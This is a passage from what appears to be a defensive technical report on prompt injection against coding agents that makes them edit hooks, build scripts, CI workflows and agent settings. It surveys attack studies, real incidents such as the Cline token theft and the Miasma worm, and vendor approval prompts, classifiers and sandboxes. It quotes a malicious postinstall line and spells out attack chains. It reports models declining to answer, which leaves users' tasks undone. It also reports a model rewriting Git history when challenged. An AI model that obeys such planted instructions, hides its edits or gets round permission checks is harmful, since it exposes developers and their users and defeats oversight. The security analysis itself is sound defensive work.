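| Chosen pairs, both adjusted | 55.7% | 45.7% |

These results are more informative because the user hadn't asked for a hook or a change of settings. They also don't quite match the paper's text, which describes success under plain requests as low, since adjusted pairs succeeded about half the time on average across all eight harms.

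In Zhou and colleagues' study, the attacker has to get the user to install two particular skills, rather than hide instructions in a project's files. Security scanners wouldn't necessarily prevent that, since each of the three the researchers tried passed more than 90% of the adjusted skills for the hook task. The study is therefore evidence that agents will write such files when their tools direct them to, but weaker evidence about prompt injection from a README.

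### The same text in different places

An agent may ignore an instruction in one place and follow it in another. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested this with a small to-do application. They put identical malicious text in a debugging guide, a log, or an error message from a service the agent was trying to fix, and made sure the agent saw the text each time.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini followed it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it |
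|---|---|---|
| Debugging guide | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error message | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The agent had been asked to get rid of the error, so advice that came with it looked like part of the job.

These runs used a simple research program around the model. Attacks succeeded less often in commercial products. Across all ten attacks, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when GPT-5.4-mini ran in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code. Both products blocked every attempt to loosen a file's permissions or add a login key until the researchers reworded the messages. But they almost always installed the attacker's chosen package or added it to the project's configuration (93.3% in Codex and 100% in Claude Code), probably because adding a package is an everyday edit to a control file.

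*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' findings. Agents were asked to set up Python projects, and in one project an error message told them to install an extra package. All nine combinations of model and agent program refused in every run. They may have refused because the package had no purpose. It wasn't in the project's list of dependencies, and the project already contained what the message said was missing. Fu and colleagues' messages, by contrast, offered an explanation for a real failure. The two studies also used mostly different models, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

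In another test, the README included an emphatic instruction for the agent to run `make setup`. The Makefile pointed Python's package installer to a settings file that added the attacker's server as a source of packages. Bagmar and Saraf ran each combination ten times.

| Agent program | Model | Runs in which it caught the attack (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 10 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 10 |
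| Claude Code | Haiku 4.5 | 0 |
| Copilot's command-line tool | Opus 4.8 | 9 |
| Copilot's command-line tool | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-codex | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4-mini | 1 |
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 0 |

Haiku often read the settings file and even quoted it, but mistook the attacker's server for an internal company server. Opus followed the chain from the Makefile to the package, opened the package without installing it, and found the harmful code.

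Sonnet's results depended heavily on the surrounding program. It caught the Makefile every time in Claude Code and never in Copilot's tool. In a different test, with an untrusted package server on the public internet, the results were reversed. A team therefore can't conclude much about a model's behaviour in one product from its record in another.

The user's request matters as well. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code in 20 real repositories to send out a fake secret, then gave Codex ordinary tasks, for 1,920 runs with GPT-5.4. They put the code in a build file when the task was to install and build the project, and in a test file for all other tasks.

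| Task | Runs in which the planted code sent the secret |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

In a closer comparison, agents warned the user in about 31% of the build runs but only 8% of the test runs. They tended to check build files but simply run test files. This supports the earlier objection that control files aren't the only risk.

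In both studies, the harmful file was already in the project. They measure whether an agent notices such a file before using it, not whether a hijacked agent would write one.

### Warning the agent in advance

If agents overlook these attacks, an obvious remedy is to tell them what to look for. It works less well than one might hope.

Zhu and colleagues gave some agents explicit security rules, such as not running unverified code. Those agents warned users more often, but the attacks didn't clearly succeed less often, in many cases because the warning came after the code had run. When a control file takes effect immediately, a late warning mainly helps with cleanup.

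More specific instructions help more, but only against the danger they cover. When Bagmar and Saraf told Codex's models to scrutinise package names and sources, detection of a hidden package source rose from 0% to as much as 93%. The same instructions did nothing to stop the models from installing a version with a known security flaw.

A broad ban stops most attacks but also blocks legitimate work. When Fu and colleagues tried a strict policy against sensitive operations, attacks succeeded in only 6.0% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% with GPT-5.4-mini, but the models completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate tasks. Few developers would keep a tool that refused most legitimate tasks. With a general warning that error messages might be unsafe, the models still completed most legitimate tasks, but attacks succeeded 94.7% and 66.0% of the time.

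### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models are often better at resisting attacks that depend on the model following an out-of-place instruction. GitInject provides some of the clearest evidence, because it tested several models from each company against the same two attacks, both delivered through instruction files.

| Company | Followed both files | Followed neither |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
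| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |

The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted the attacks, but Google's didn't. Opus is larger than Sonnet or Haiku, so its better result may be due to its size rather than how new it is. Isbarov and colleagues caution against inferring a trend from two attacks per model.

More recent tests are encouraging. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers replayed 43 real attacks posted on GitHub to five models current in late 2026. Four of the models never carried out the attacker's instruction. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in eight cases. Most of those involved agents that sort new issues, a job for which developers would naturally choose a small, cheap model.

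Each model faced each attack only once, and the tools were simulated, which GitInject showed can hide attacks that work in practice. Some of the resistance came from models giving no answer, as Claude Opus did in 22 of the 43 runs and Sonnet in 16. That stops the attack but leaves the user's task undone.

Training can help too. *SecPO* used it to reduce successful attacks on an open model about tenfold, even when the attacks were adapted to the trained model. Most of the attacks that still succeeded resembled ordinary persuasion, such as a claim that an extra step was required.

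Newer models have improved less clearly at noticing a harmful line in a file that they have good reason to use. Such a line can look like an ordinary test or setup command, which gives the model no suspicious instruction to refuse. GPT-5.4 ignored both of GitInject's malicious instruction files, yet in Zhu and colleagues' experiment it ran the planted test code almost half the time. GPT-5.5 was also among the most vulnerable models in that study, and it missed the poisoned Makefile in all ten of Bagmar and Saraf's runs.

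A low success rate does not always mean that a model is careful. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with unmodified skills, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, installed the Git hook far less often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2.9% against 31.4%). It may have been worse at combining two skills. If so, a more capable model would be more dangerous unless it was also more suspicious.

Agents don't always remove a planted instruction when they notice it. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes tests of malicious text in instruction files and other files that agents keep between sessions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out a suspicious rule to the user. In another, GPT-5.2 moved the attacker's text to a different file, where a later session might read it again.

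Even a low success rate can matter for control files. Suppose a model follows one malicious instruction in 200, and a company's agents read 1,000 such instructions in a year. On average, the agents would follow five. If each instruction made the agent run a single command, the company would have five incidents, but if each added a line to a build file that the team then merged, those lines could keep running until somebody found them.

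## What attacks outside the laboratory have shown

Attackers have been changing control files in real projects since at least August 2025, and in one case they changed them in thousands of repositories within a few hours. In most documented cases, a person or a self-spreading program made the change with a stolen credential. Agents were involved in some of these attacks, but there seems to be no confirmed case in which a hijacked agent edited a workflow or build script and a team then merged and used the edit.

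### The theft of Cline's npm token

On 21 December 2025, the company behind the coding agent Cline added a workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues in Cline's public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions, and Claude could run shell commands. Khan's *Clinejection* explains how an attacker could use the workflow to steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

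The title contains an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before doing anything else. npm runs the package's lifecycle script before Claude can inspect it. Claude's job had little worth stealing, since its token could barely change anything and its only stored secret was a key for Anthropic's API. But the job shared a cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. The attacker's program could flood the cache until GitHub discarded the real files, then replace them with its own. The nightly workflow would load those files and run them with access to the publishing tokens, which also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

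Khan tried the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no answer despite several more attempts, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

Someone else had probably attacked the project already. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed in a way that Khan recognised from his own published tool for cache attacks. The tool overwrites the `action.yml` file, on the runner, that controls the standard step for fetching a project's code. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials.

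Cline told Khan the next day that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the npm page it used to check showed no active tokens. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. It differed from the previous one by a single line in `package.json`, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces:

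```
"postinstall": "npm install -g openclaw@latest"
```

The compromised Cline release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the machines of people who had asked only for Cline. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes after publication, based on the times in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, but it stayed available for about eight hours. The Hacker News reported that the release did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

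The person with the token changed `package.json` only in the copy on npm, so Cline's developers had no pull request to review. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious way to get the token but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Even if the attacker did hijack Claude, Claude probably just ran an install command, and the malicious program would have done the rest. The token still worked two weeks after the last suspicious run.

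### A replaced script at Nx

In August 2025, an attacker stole the npm token for Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives the Nx team's account of how it happened.

The Nx team had added a workflow that checked pull request titles. It used the `pull_request_target` event and copied each title into a shell command, so an attacker could run commands by putting them in a title. This didn't require an AI model. The job token could write to the repository because Nx still used GitHub's old default permissions. The attacker used the token to create a branch in which a malicious script replaced one of Nx's CI scripts, then started the publishing workflow on that branch. The workflow ran the script with access to the npm token. The attacker then deleted the branch and the records of the runs.

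Nx required reviews for its own developers' pull requests, but that didn't protect against a script that ran from an unmerged branch. Removing the flawed workflow from the main branch didn't stop the attack either. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the team removed it on 22 August, a day after adding it, and the attacker used a remaining copy on 24 August. GitHub's default-branch rule of December 2025 now prevents attackers from using such copies.

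On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages. Strumpflohner says they were available for four hours, but the advisory text on OSV suggests that two of the less important packages stayed up for nearly 12 hours, until the next morning. The packages' install script searched for credentials, partly by running AI tools such as Claude and Gemini that it found on the victim's machine, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. Strumpflohner also advises victims to check `~/.bashrc`, the terminal's start-up file, for an added shutdown command. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that the attack affected 2,180 GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories.

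### Hidden instructions in public issues

In June 2026, Microsoft reported seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI agents from several vendors. One repository issue contained instructions hidden in an HTML comment.

In another case, an agent made a harmful edit in a fork of a large documentation project. The agent handled every new issue and could search files, read them and open pull requests. The attacker posted an issue that looked like a request for "diagnostic telemetry". It contained instructions to find the file with a certain heading, add specific content to it and open a pull request immediately. The agent found the file and added an invisible image tag. If somebody had merged the change, the published page would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions.

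Microsoft reports no merge and believes the attacker was using the fork to test which messages worked. The bot changed a documentation page rather than a control file, but it could perhaps have changed a build script with the same tools if its permissions allowed it.

Some hidden text in issues targets workflows rather than agents. On 1 September 2026, someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays the findings of the security company Radware. The posts contained shell commands for workflows that paste such text directly into shell code, a mistake Nx also made. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but couldn't tell whether they had altered any code.

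### Worms that plant workflows and settings

The strongest evidence that attackers value control files comes from worms, programs that spread by themselves. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, arrived in npm packages and searched each infected machine for credentials. According to Wiz, when the worm found a GitHub token, it added a workflow to every repository the token could reach that sent the repository's secrets to the attacker.

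A second version of the Shai-Hulud worm compromised 796 npm packages in November, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). RedHunt Labs' *Sha1-Hulud* describes how it also turned infected machines into self-hosted runners, which let the attacker control them through GitHub. Aikido thinks the attacker got into one victim, PostHog, through a workflow that ran code from strangers' pull requests. PostHog had merged that workflow 74 days earlier.

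In 2026 the worms began planting editor and agent settings too. The Megalodon figures below are StepSecurity's, as reported in VPNCentral's *Attackers Abuse Trusted Developer Tools to Steal Source Code and Secrets*. The Mini Shai-Hulud figures come from OpenSourceMalware, and the Miasma figures come from SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*.

| Campaign | What it planted | Reported reach |
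|---|---|---|
| Megalodon, May 2026 | CI workflows disguised as routine changes | 5,561 public repositories in six hours |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | VS Code tasks and commands that run when Claude Code starts | Up to 50 branches in each repository |
| Miasma, June 2026 | Settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code, and a `test` script | More than 120 repositories |

One of Miasma's victims was Ionut-Cristian Florescu, who maintains a popular component for displaying tables on web pages. In *The Bot That Never Was*, Florescu (2026) describes how the worm pushed the same commit to five of his repositories within 49 seconds. One of the six files it changed was a program that steals credentials, and the other five were meant to start that program when somebody opened the project in an editor or agent, or ran `npm test`.

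Cursor's file contained a rule telling the agent to run the program "to initialize the project environment", rather than a command for the editor to run. The malware changed the control file first and then used it to try to hijack an agent, whereas in a hijacked agent's edit the hijacking comes first.

Fogel (2026) argues in *Your agents answer to Hades* that VS Code's trust prompt offers little protection inside a company, because developers readily trust a colleague's repository and can't know that someone has stolen the colleague's token.

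The planted files often stayed in place for days. On 5 June, SafeDep published a list of 123 infected repositories. Six days later, 86 of them (70%) still contained the malicious program, 21 were clean, and 16 had been taken offline or made private. Some owners had cleaned only the main branch. The maintainers of MeterSphere, a testing platform, removed the files from the main branch of one repository on 8 June, but three other branches still had the program on 11 June.

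In a separate campaign that GitGuardian describes, the attacker also tried to add agent instruction files to LangChain, LlamaIndex and Gemini CLI, all widely used AI projects, by opening pull requests. But attackers still usually gain access with stolen credentials. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) reports two more campaigns that used stolen credentials to compromise workflows.

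An attacker who already has a token has little need to hijack an agent. With the token, the attacker can change five repositories in under a minute, whereas a prompt injection has to reach a suitable agent and get past the model's training and perhaps a reviewer. This may partly explain why there are no known edits by hijacked agents.

### Has anyone merged and used a hijacked agent's edit?

Neither the incident reports described above nor a search on 6 December 2026 of news published since September turned up a confirmed case of a team merging and using a hijacked agent's edit to a workflow or build script. The nearest cases are the unmerged documentation change that Microsoft saw and the Cline attack, in which an agent may have run the first command.

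This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the usual records rarely show whether a person or an agent made an edit. Whoever makes a commit can enter any name as its author. Fogel found part of the Miasma family's malware in a commit by "claude", with Claude's picture, but somebody had set that name deliberately. Claude Code normally leaves the developer as the author and adds a line naming Claude as co-author. Of the 808 Miasma commits that SafeDep catalogued, all but three had the real maintainer's name on them, although the worm had made them.

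GitHub's own logs are more reliable, but they record which credential was used, not who or what used it. Florescu couldn't work out from public information how the attacker had got in. The logs later showed that someone had used his command-line token from an address in Microsoft's cloud, so the activity clearly hadn't come from his laptop. If a hijacked agent on his laptop had used the token, the log entry would have shown his usual address and looked normal.

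The Nx attacker also removed traces of the attack by deleting the branch and the workflow runs, and an agent with enough access could do much the same. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model rewrote the project's Git history when challenged, apparently without an attacker directing it.

Nobody has yet confirmed how the Cline attacker got the token, even though conditions for an investigation were unusually good. The project was public, Khan was already watching its workflow runs, and several security companies examined the altered package. A company that finds a strange line in a private Makefile has none of that outside help and usually has little reason to publish what it finds.

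The lack of a confirmed case still suggests that none has caused a large public theft, which would probably have come to light because many researchers would be eager to report the first case. Smaller or private cases could easily go unrecognised.

The agent's session log would be the most useful record if it showed both the text the agent read and the edit it then requested. Without such a log, an investigator who found a harmful line committed under a developer's name would probably suspect a stolen token first.

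## Rules that limit which files an agent may edit

To guard a control file, the program around a coding agent's model can ask the user before a write, have a second model judge the write, or rely on the operating system to refuse it. Most products combine these methods, mainly to protect Git's internal files and the agent's own settings. They give little special protection to `package.json`, the Makefile and CI workflows, which agents often have good reason to edit.

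### Asking the user

VS Code has had a check for sensitive files since September 2025. When the agent uses an editing tool, VS Code compares the file's path with a list of patterns and, if the list requires it, asks the user before saving. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* gives this example:

```
"chat.tools.edits.autoApprove": {
  "**/*": true,
  "**/.vscode/*.json": false,
  "**/.env": false
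}
```

The asterisks are wildcards. The first pattern allows edits to every file without the user's approval, and the other two make exceptions for JSON files in a `.vscode` folder and for `.env`, which often contains passwords. With this list, an agent would need the user's approval to add a task to `tasks.json`.

It isn't clear which files the check covers when nobody has written any patterns. GitHub (2025) announced that the agent would ask before changing "certain files", which suggests a built-in list, but VS Code's settings reference gives an empty list as the default. A team that relies on this check should write its own patterns. Snowflake, a data company, publishes a longer default list that requires approval for `.git`, `.vscode` settings, `package.json` and several other project files.

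An agent can sometimes edit a file that matches a pattern without triggering a prompt. In Copilot sessions, the user can allow everything, and a saved approval for the exact file also lets later edits through. These approvals can remain in effect after the editor restarts. A developer who picks "Always Allow" for `tasks.json` after reading one harmless edit has also approved future edits she hasn't seen.

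Claude Code has a built-in list of protected paths. According to Anthropic, on 24 November 2026 it included the folders `.git`, `.vscode`, `.devcontainer`, `.claude` and `.husky` (where many JavaScript teams keep shared Git hooks), and files such as `.bashrc`, `.npmrc` and `.mcp.json`. The list had grown since September, mostly to cover settings that reach the agent by less common routes, such as a settings file that the user names on the command line.

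What happens when an agent tries to write to a file depends on the permission mode. The middle column below follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood in September 2026.

| Permission mode | Write to a protected path | Write to another project file |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `acceptEdits` | Asks the user | Allows it |
| `plan` | Sends it to a second model, or asks the user if auto mode isn't available | Blocks it until the user approves the plan |
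| `auto` | Sends it to a second model | Allows it |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses it | Refuses it unless a rule allows it |
| `bypassPermissions` | Allows it | Allows it |

A rule in a settings file can't approve writes to protected paths in advance, because Claude Code checks the path before it applies such rules. Otherwise, one added line could allow later edits anywhere in the `.claude` folder. But when Claude Code prompts the user about a write to that folder, it can also offer to allow further edits there for the rest of the session. A user who accepts this during a harmless change won't see a prompt if the agent later makes a harmful one.

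### Letting a second model judge the write

In auto mode, Claude Code saves ordinary edits to project files without review. It sends writes to protected paths, along with most shell commands, to a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier. The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` file and the agent's tool requests, except read-only ones. Claude Code removes tool results, so a malicious README or web page can't influence the classifier directly. Anthropic's documentation describes this separation for requests that Claude Code itself sends, but it is less specific about the check on Anthropic's servers that many sessions now use instead.

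`CLAUDE.md` looks like a weaker point. It isn't on Claude Code's protected list, so an agent in auto mode can edit it without review, and Isbarov and colleagues misled reviewing agents through this file. They didn't test auto mode's classifier, which may be harder to mislead this way.

A path list treats every new Git hook alike, whereas a classifier model can check each one against the user's request. It can block a new hook when the developer asked for a spreadsheet button, and when she asked for a hook, it can approve the write without asking her to confirm.

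This helps less when the harmful line is part of an edit the user requested. In the Cuckoo Attack tests, the researchers asked for an MCP server and the agent wrote an entry with an extra command. A classifier would receive that entry but not the README that suggested it, so it would have to flag the command as suspicious from the entry alone.

The classifier also covers part of what the path list leaves out. By default it blocks a commit or push of code that would send secrets outside the repository when run, such as a CI workflow that passes a secret to a service that doesn't already receive it. The rule applies on every branch, whether or not the push starts the workflow. Checking unmerged branches is sensible because their workflows can already run with the repository's secrets. To lift the block, the user has to approve sending the secrets out, not just tell the agent to push. The classifier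 also stops the agent from disabling CI checks or merging a pull request that no person has approved.

This protection applies only when the agent makes the commit while the classifier is active. The classifier doesn't check the agent's work if the developer commits it from her own terminal. The rule about secrets covers data leaving the repository or a deployment exposing more than before, so it might not catch a workflow edit that does harm in another way, such as altering the program a team releases.

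If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a run with no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen. Each check takes time and, on some accounts, costs money, which may help explain why ordinary edits skip the check.

Other products have similar reviewers. According to VS Code's guide to approvals, "Assisted permissions" has a model assess every tool call and asks the user about any that the model doesn't approve. OpenAI says that Codex's "Auto-Review" preset sends requests that would otherwise go to the user to an automatic reviewer, and that an entry in Codex's settings file determines who reviews them. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and Microsoft warns that its model can make mistakes.

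### Making the file read-only

Codex relies more on the operating system. In its default setup for editing a project, the agent's commands can write to the project folder but not to the `.git` and `.codex` folders inside it, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. The operating system blocks commands that try to change files in read-only folders, using the built-in Seatbelt sandbox on macOS and a combination of tools, including bubblewrap, on Linux.

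The refusal applies however the agent attempts the change. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs Codex starts, such as Git, package managers and test runners, inherit the same limits. If a test script tried to rewrite a file in `.codex`, the sandbox would block the write. A check on the agent's editing tools would miss it, because the agent asked only to run the tests.

Users can add folders and files to the read-only set. OpenAI's own example does this for `.devcontainer`, and a team could do the same for its workflows and Makefile:

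```
default_permissions = "project-edit"

[permissions.project-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".github/workflows" = "read"
"Makefile" = "read"
```

The `extends` line keeps the built-in protections, which a profile written from scratch may lack. OpenAI labels these profiles beta, and Codex generally ignores them if any configuration file it loads contains one of the older sandbox settings. A team should therefore test that a forbidden write fails before relying on the profile.

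The code editor Zed is even stricter about Git. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can never write to Git's metadata, even if the user has approved writing everywhere else. The user can get around this only by letting a command run without the sandbox. The sandbox covers the agent's terminal commands but not its editing tools. Zed asks the user before using those by default, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*.

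Codex and Zed also differ when the sandbox isn't available. On macOS, Codex doesn't run a command if it can't enforce the user's policy. On Linux, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning in its output, which the user could easily miss.

An agent in one of these sandboxes can't commit its own work without permission to go outside the sandbox, because `git commit` writes to the read-only `.git` folder. Developers who let agents commit many times a day therefore face a new permission prompt, even though the rule was meant to reduce prompts.

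### What the four products protect

The table shows how each product treats an agent's writes. The Claude Code column is based on the list of 24 November 2026, and the other columns are based on the vendors' documentation as of late 2026. As in the earlier table, "Protected" means the outcome depends on the permission mode.

| File or folder | Claude Code | VS Code | Codex, default setup | Zed, default setup |
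|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.git` | Protected | Asks if a pattern covers it | Read-only | Read-only for sandboxed commands; asks before other edits |
| Git hooks | Protected, including `.husky` | Asks if a pattern covers them | Read-only in `.git/hooks`; `.husky` is writable | Same as `.git`; asks before editing `.husky` |
| Editor settings | Protected | Asks if a pattern covers them, as in Microsoft's example | Writable | Asks, even with auto-approval on for Zed's own settings |
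| The agent's own settings | Protected | Same as editor settings | Read-only in `.codex` | Asks, even with auto-approval on |
| `package.json` | Ordinary file | Asks if a pattern covers it | Writable | Asks, as for any edit |
| Makefile | Ordinary file | Asks if a pattern covers it | Writable | Asks, as for any edit |
| `.github/workflows` | Ordinary file, but in auto mode the classifier reviews commits and pushes | Asks if a pattern covers it | Writable | Asks, as for any edit |

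OpenAI gives `.git` and `.codex` as examples of protected folders, so Codex may protect others too. Zed's entries for settings describe its editing tools. Zed's sandbox makes only Git metadata read-only, so a terminal command the user approved could apparently change Zed settings stored in the project.

Claude Code's list includes nothing from the last three rows. In September, Anthropic said the list was meant to prevent accidental damage to the repository's state and to Claude's own configuration, which is a narrower aim than covering every file that can run a command.

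Usefulness probably explains most of the gap. An agent can't add a library without changing `package.json`, and a new build step may mean changing the Makefile. If it had to ask permission each time, developers would soon look for a way to turn the prompts off. Claude Code does protect `.npmrc` and the file that sets which version of the build tool Gradle a project downloads. These files can also change what a build runs, but people seldom edit them. So whether a file is protected seems to depend more on how often developers need to edit it than on how much harm an edit could do.

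This reasoning is less convincing for CI workflows. Agents change CI files in only a small share of their pull requests, as Ghaleb found, so asking before those edits would interrupt few tasks. A team using Claude Code can add the prompt itself:

```
"ask": ["Edit(.github/workflows/**)"]
```

Anthropic recommends rules of this type for people who want a person to check an agent's pushes and pull requests. The rules prompt the user even in auto mode. A rule about editing a file may not apply when a script rewrites that file, so it is safer to also require a prompt before a push.

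### Why a project can't start Claude Code in auto mode

A project's `.claude/settings.json` can set the permission mode in which Claude Code starts, but the values `auto` and `bypassPermissions` have no effect there or in the project's `.claude/settings.local.json`. Users can choose these two modes in their personal settings or when they start a session, and an organisation can set a starting mode for its members.

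The files differ in who can write them. Project settings come with the repository, so a stranger may have written them, and a hijacked agent normally works in the same folder. If a project file could remove the approval prompts, an attacker could do so by changing one line, as with Copilot in 2025. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to sessions on its cloud service, where a repository's settings can't turn on `bypassPermissions`.

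A project can still set `acceptEdits`, which overrides the user's setting. The agent could then edit `package.json` and the workflows without asking, but not the protected paths.

If a project file specifies auto mode, Claude Code uses its built-in default instead of the mode in the user's personal settings. That default is now auto mode for terminal sessions, so Anthropic's documentation seems to imply that a developer who prefers Manual would still get auto mode in such a project. She can avoid this by starting the session with `--permission-mode default`, where `default` means Manual. An organisation can also turn auto mode off for everyone.

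Refusing `auto` from a project file was more useful when Manual was the built-in default, but refusing `bypassPermissions` still matters because that mode removes the protection for Git's files and the agent's settings.

### Adding a lint check

Suppose the developer with the spreadsheet button now asks her agent to "add a lint check before each commit and in CI". To do this, the agent:

- adds a linter and a `lint` script to `package.json`
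- runs `npm install` to download the linter
- writes a `pre-commit` hook in `.git/hooks` that runs `npm run lint`
- runs `chmod` to make the hook executable
- adds `npm run lint` to the CI workflow
- commits the tracked files and pushes them

The request is legitimate and touches the most sensitive parts of the project. We assume that nobody has saved any approvals and that the agent runs each command separately.

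In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer sees seven prompts, counting the commit and the push separately. In `acceptEdits` mode she sees five, because Claude Code changes `package.json` and the workflow without asking. In auto mode she probably sees none, because the classifier reviews the hook and the commands and is likely to approve them, given that she asked for a check before each commit. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses to write the hook even if a rule allows edits in general, so the agent can complete only part of the task.

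In VS Code, with Microsoft's example patterns and Manual permissions, the agent can make all three file edits, including the hook, without a prompt. VS Code does prompt the developer before running `chmod`, which its default rules never approve automatically, but by then the agent has already written the hook, and the prompt covers only the command. If the team adds a pattern for `.git`, VS Code prompts the developer before saving the hook, as long as the agent uses an editing tool.

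**Codex** can change `package.json` and the workflow freely. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that network access is off by default, so `npm install` and the push need approval. Writing the hook and committing also need approval, because both change files in `.git`. The developer therefore gets about four requests, all for actions outside the sandbox.

By default, Zed's agent needs the user's permission for each file edit and command. With the sandbox on, it also needs permission for network connections and has to run commits outside the sandbox.

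Suppose a web page about the linter hijacks the agent, and the agent adds a harmful second command to the `lint` script in `package.json`. The hook and the workflow still contain only `npm run lint`, as the developer expects. She could inspect and approve both, and the harmful command would still run on every commit and CI run. Protecting the hook doesn't help much, because it runs whatever `lint` script the unprotected `package.json` defines.

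In Codex and Zed, the commit has to run outside the sandbox, so Git starts the hook there too, and the hook runs the `lint` script with the developer's full access. When she approves a routine `git commit`, she in effect also approves everything in the script. To catch this, she would have to read the change to `package.json` before the first commit.

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier has a better chance of catching this. When it reviews the commit, its input includes the agent's earlier request to edit `package.json`, and its rules mention scripts that read stored secrets and send them out. It may still miss one extra command in a long session.

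### When there are too many prompts

The lint check needs seven approvals in Manual mode. A developer who makes ten requests of that size in a day would answer 70 prompts, perhaps none of them harmful. She would learn that the right answer is nearly always yes, and might stop reading the prompts.

This habit is called approval fatigue, and OpenAI's sandbox guide gives it as a reason for using a sandbox, which lets the agent do routine work without asking. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own approach, in which everyday actions should cause no friction and riskier ones should stop for review. The sandbox guide has no measurements to support the idea of approval fatigue, but the idea fits what developers told Liu and colleagues. Most of the developers meant to keep using auto-approval even though they understood the risk.

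A short list of protected paths makes each prompt more informative. In Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode, ordinary edits inside the project don't cause a prompt, so a developer who sees one for a file edit knows that the file is unusual. Adding `package.json` to the list would close a gap in protection, but it would also make prompts common, and the developer might then approve a hook as quickly as a new library.

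The content of the prompt matters too. In the Cuckoo Attack tests, a prompt that highlighted the extra command might have helped the developer recognise the wrong line, but more prompts wouldn't have. VS Code does something similar for terminal commands, with an experimental badge that shows a model's assessment of the risk. The badge could help people decide where to look, but they might also come to trust it and read nothing else.

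Having a second model answer the prompts avoids tiring people, but the model makes mistakes too. This approach probably works best for frequent, low-risk requests, with a few explicit rules that always bring in a person. Anthropic supports this combination and also warns that a limit stated only in conversation, such as "don't push", may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so an important limit should be in a rule.

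### Where the checks fail

VS Code's security guide warns that the editor's sensitive-file check may not stop changes made by commands and other tools. A script that the user has allowed can write to a file that an editing tool would need approval to change. VS Code also detects file writes by commands, but by default it requires approval only for writes outside the project.

Such changes can also be harder to review. VS Code's list of pending edits includes only those made with supported editing tools, so Microsoft tells users to check the Source Control view for the rest. But that view won't show a new script in `.git/hooks` either, because Git doesn't track its own folder. The usual advice to review changes before committing therefore doesn't work for Git hooks, which makes them a particularly good case for a read-only rule.

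With its sandbox on, VS Code can approve a sandboxed command in a Copilot session before checking the user's terminal rules. A user whose rules normally require approval for `chmod` may therefore not get a prompt, though the sandbox still limits what the command can reach.

A check on a file's path can fail because the path may lead to a different file. A symbolic link is a file that points to another, so an edit to a harmless-looking name can change a protected file. Claude Code follows such links before deciding whether to allow a write. In auto mode, if the agent asks to write to an ordinary path that leads to a protected one, Claude Code asks the user instead of leaving the decision to the classifier. Zed's documentation describes how the same name can refer to different files at different moments, so a correct check can become wrong before the write happens.

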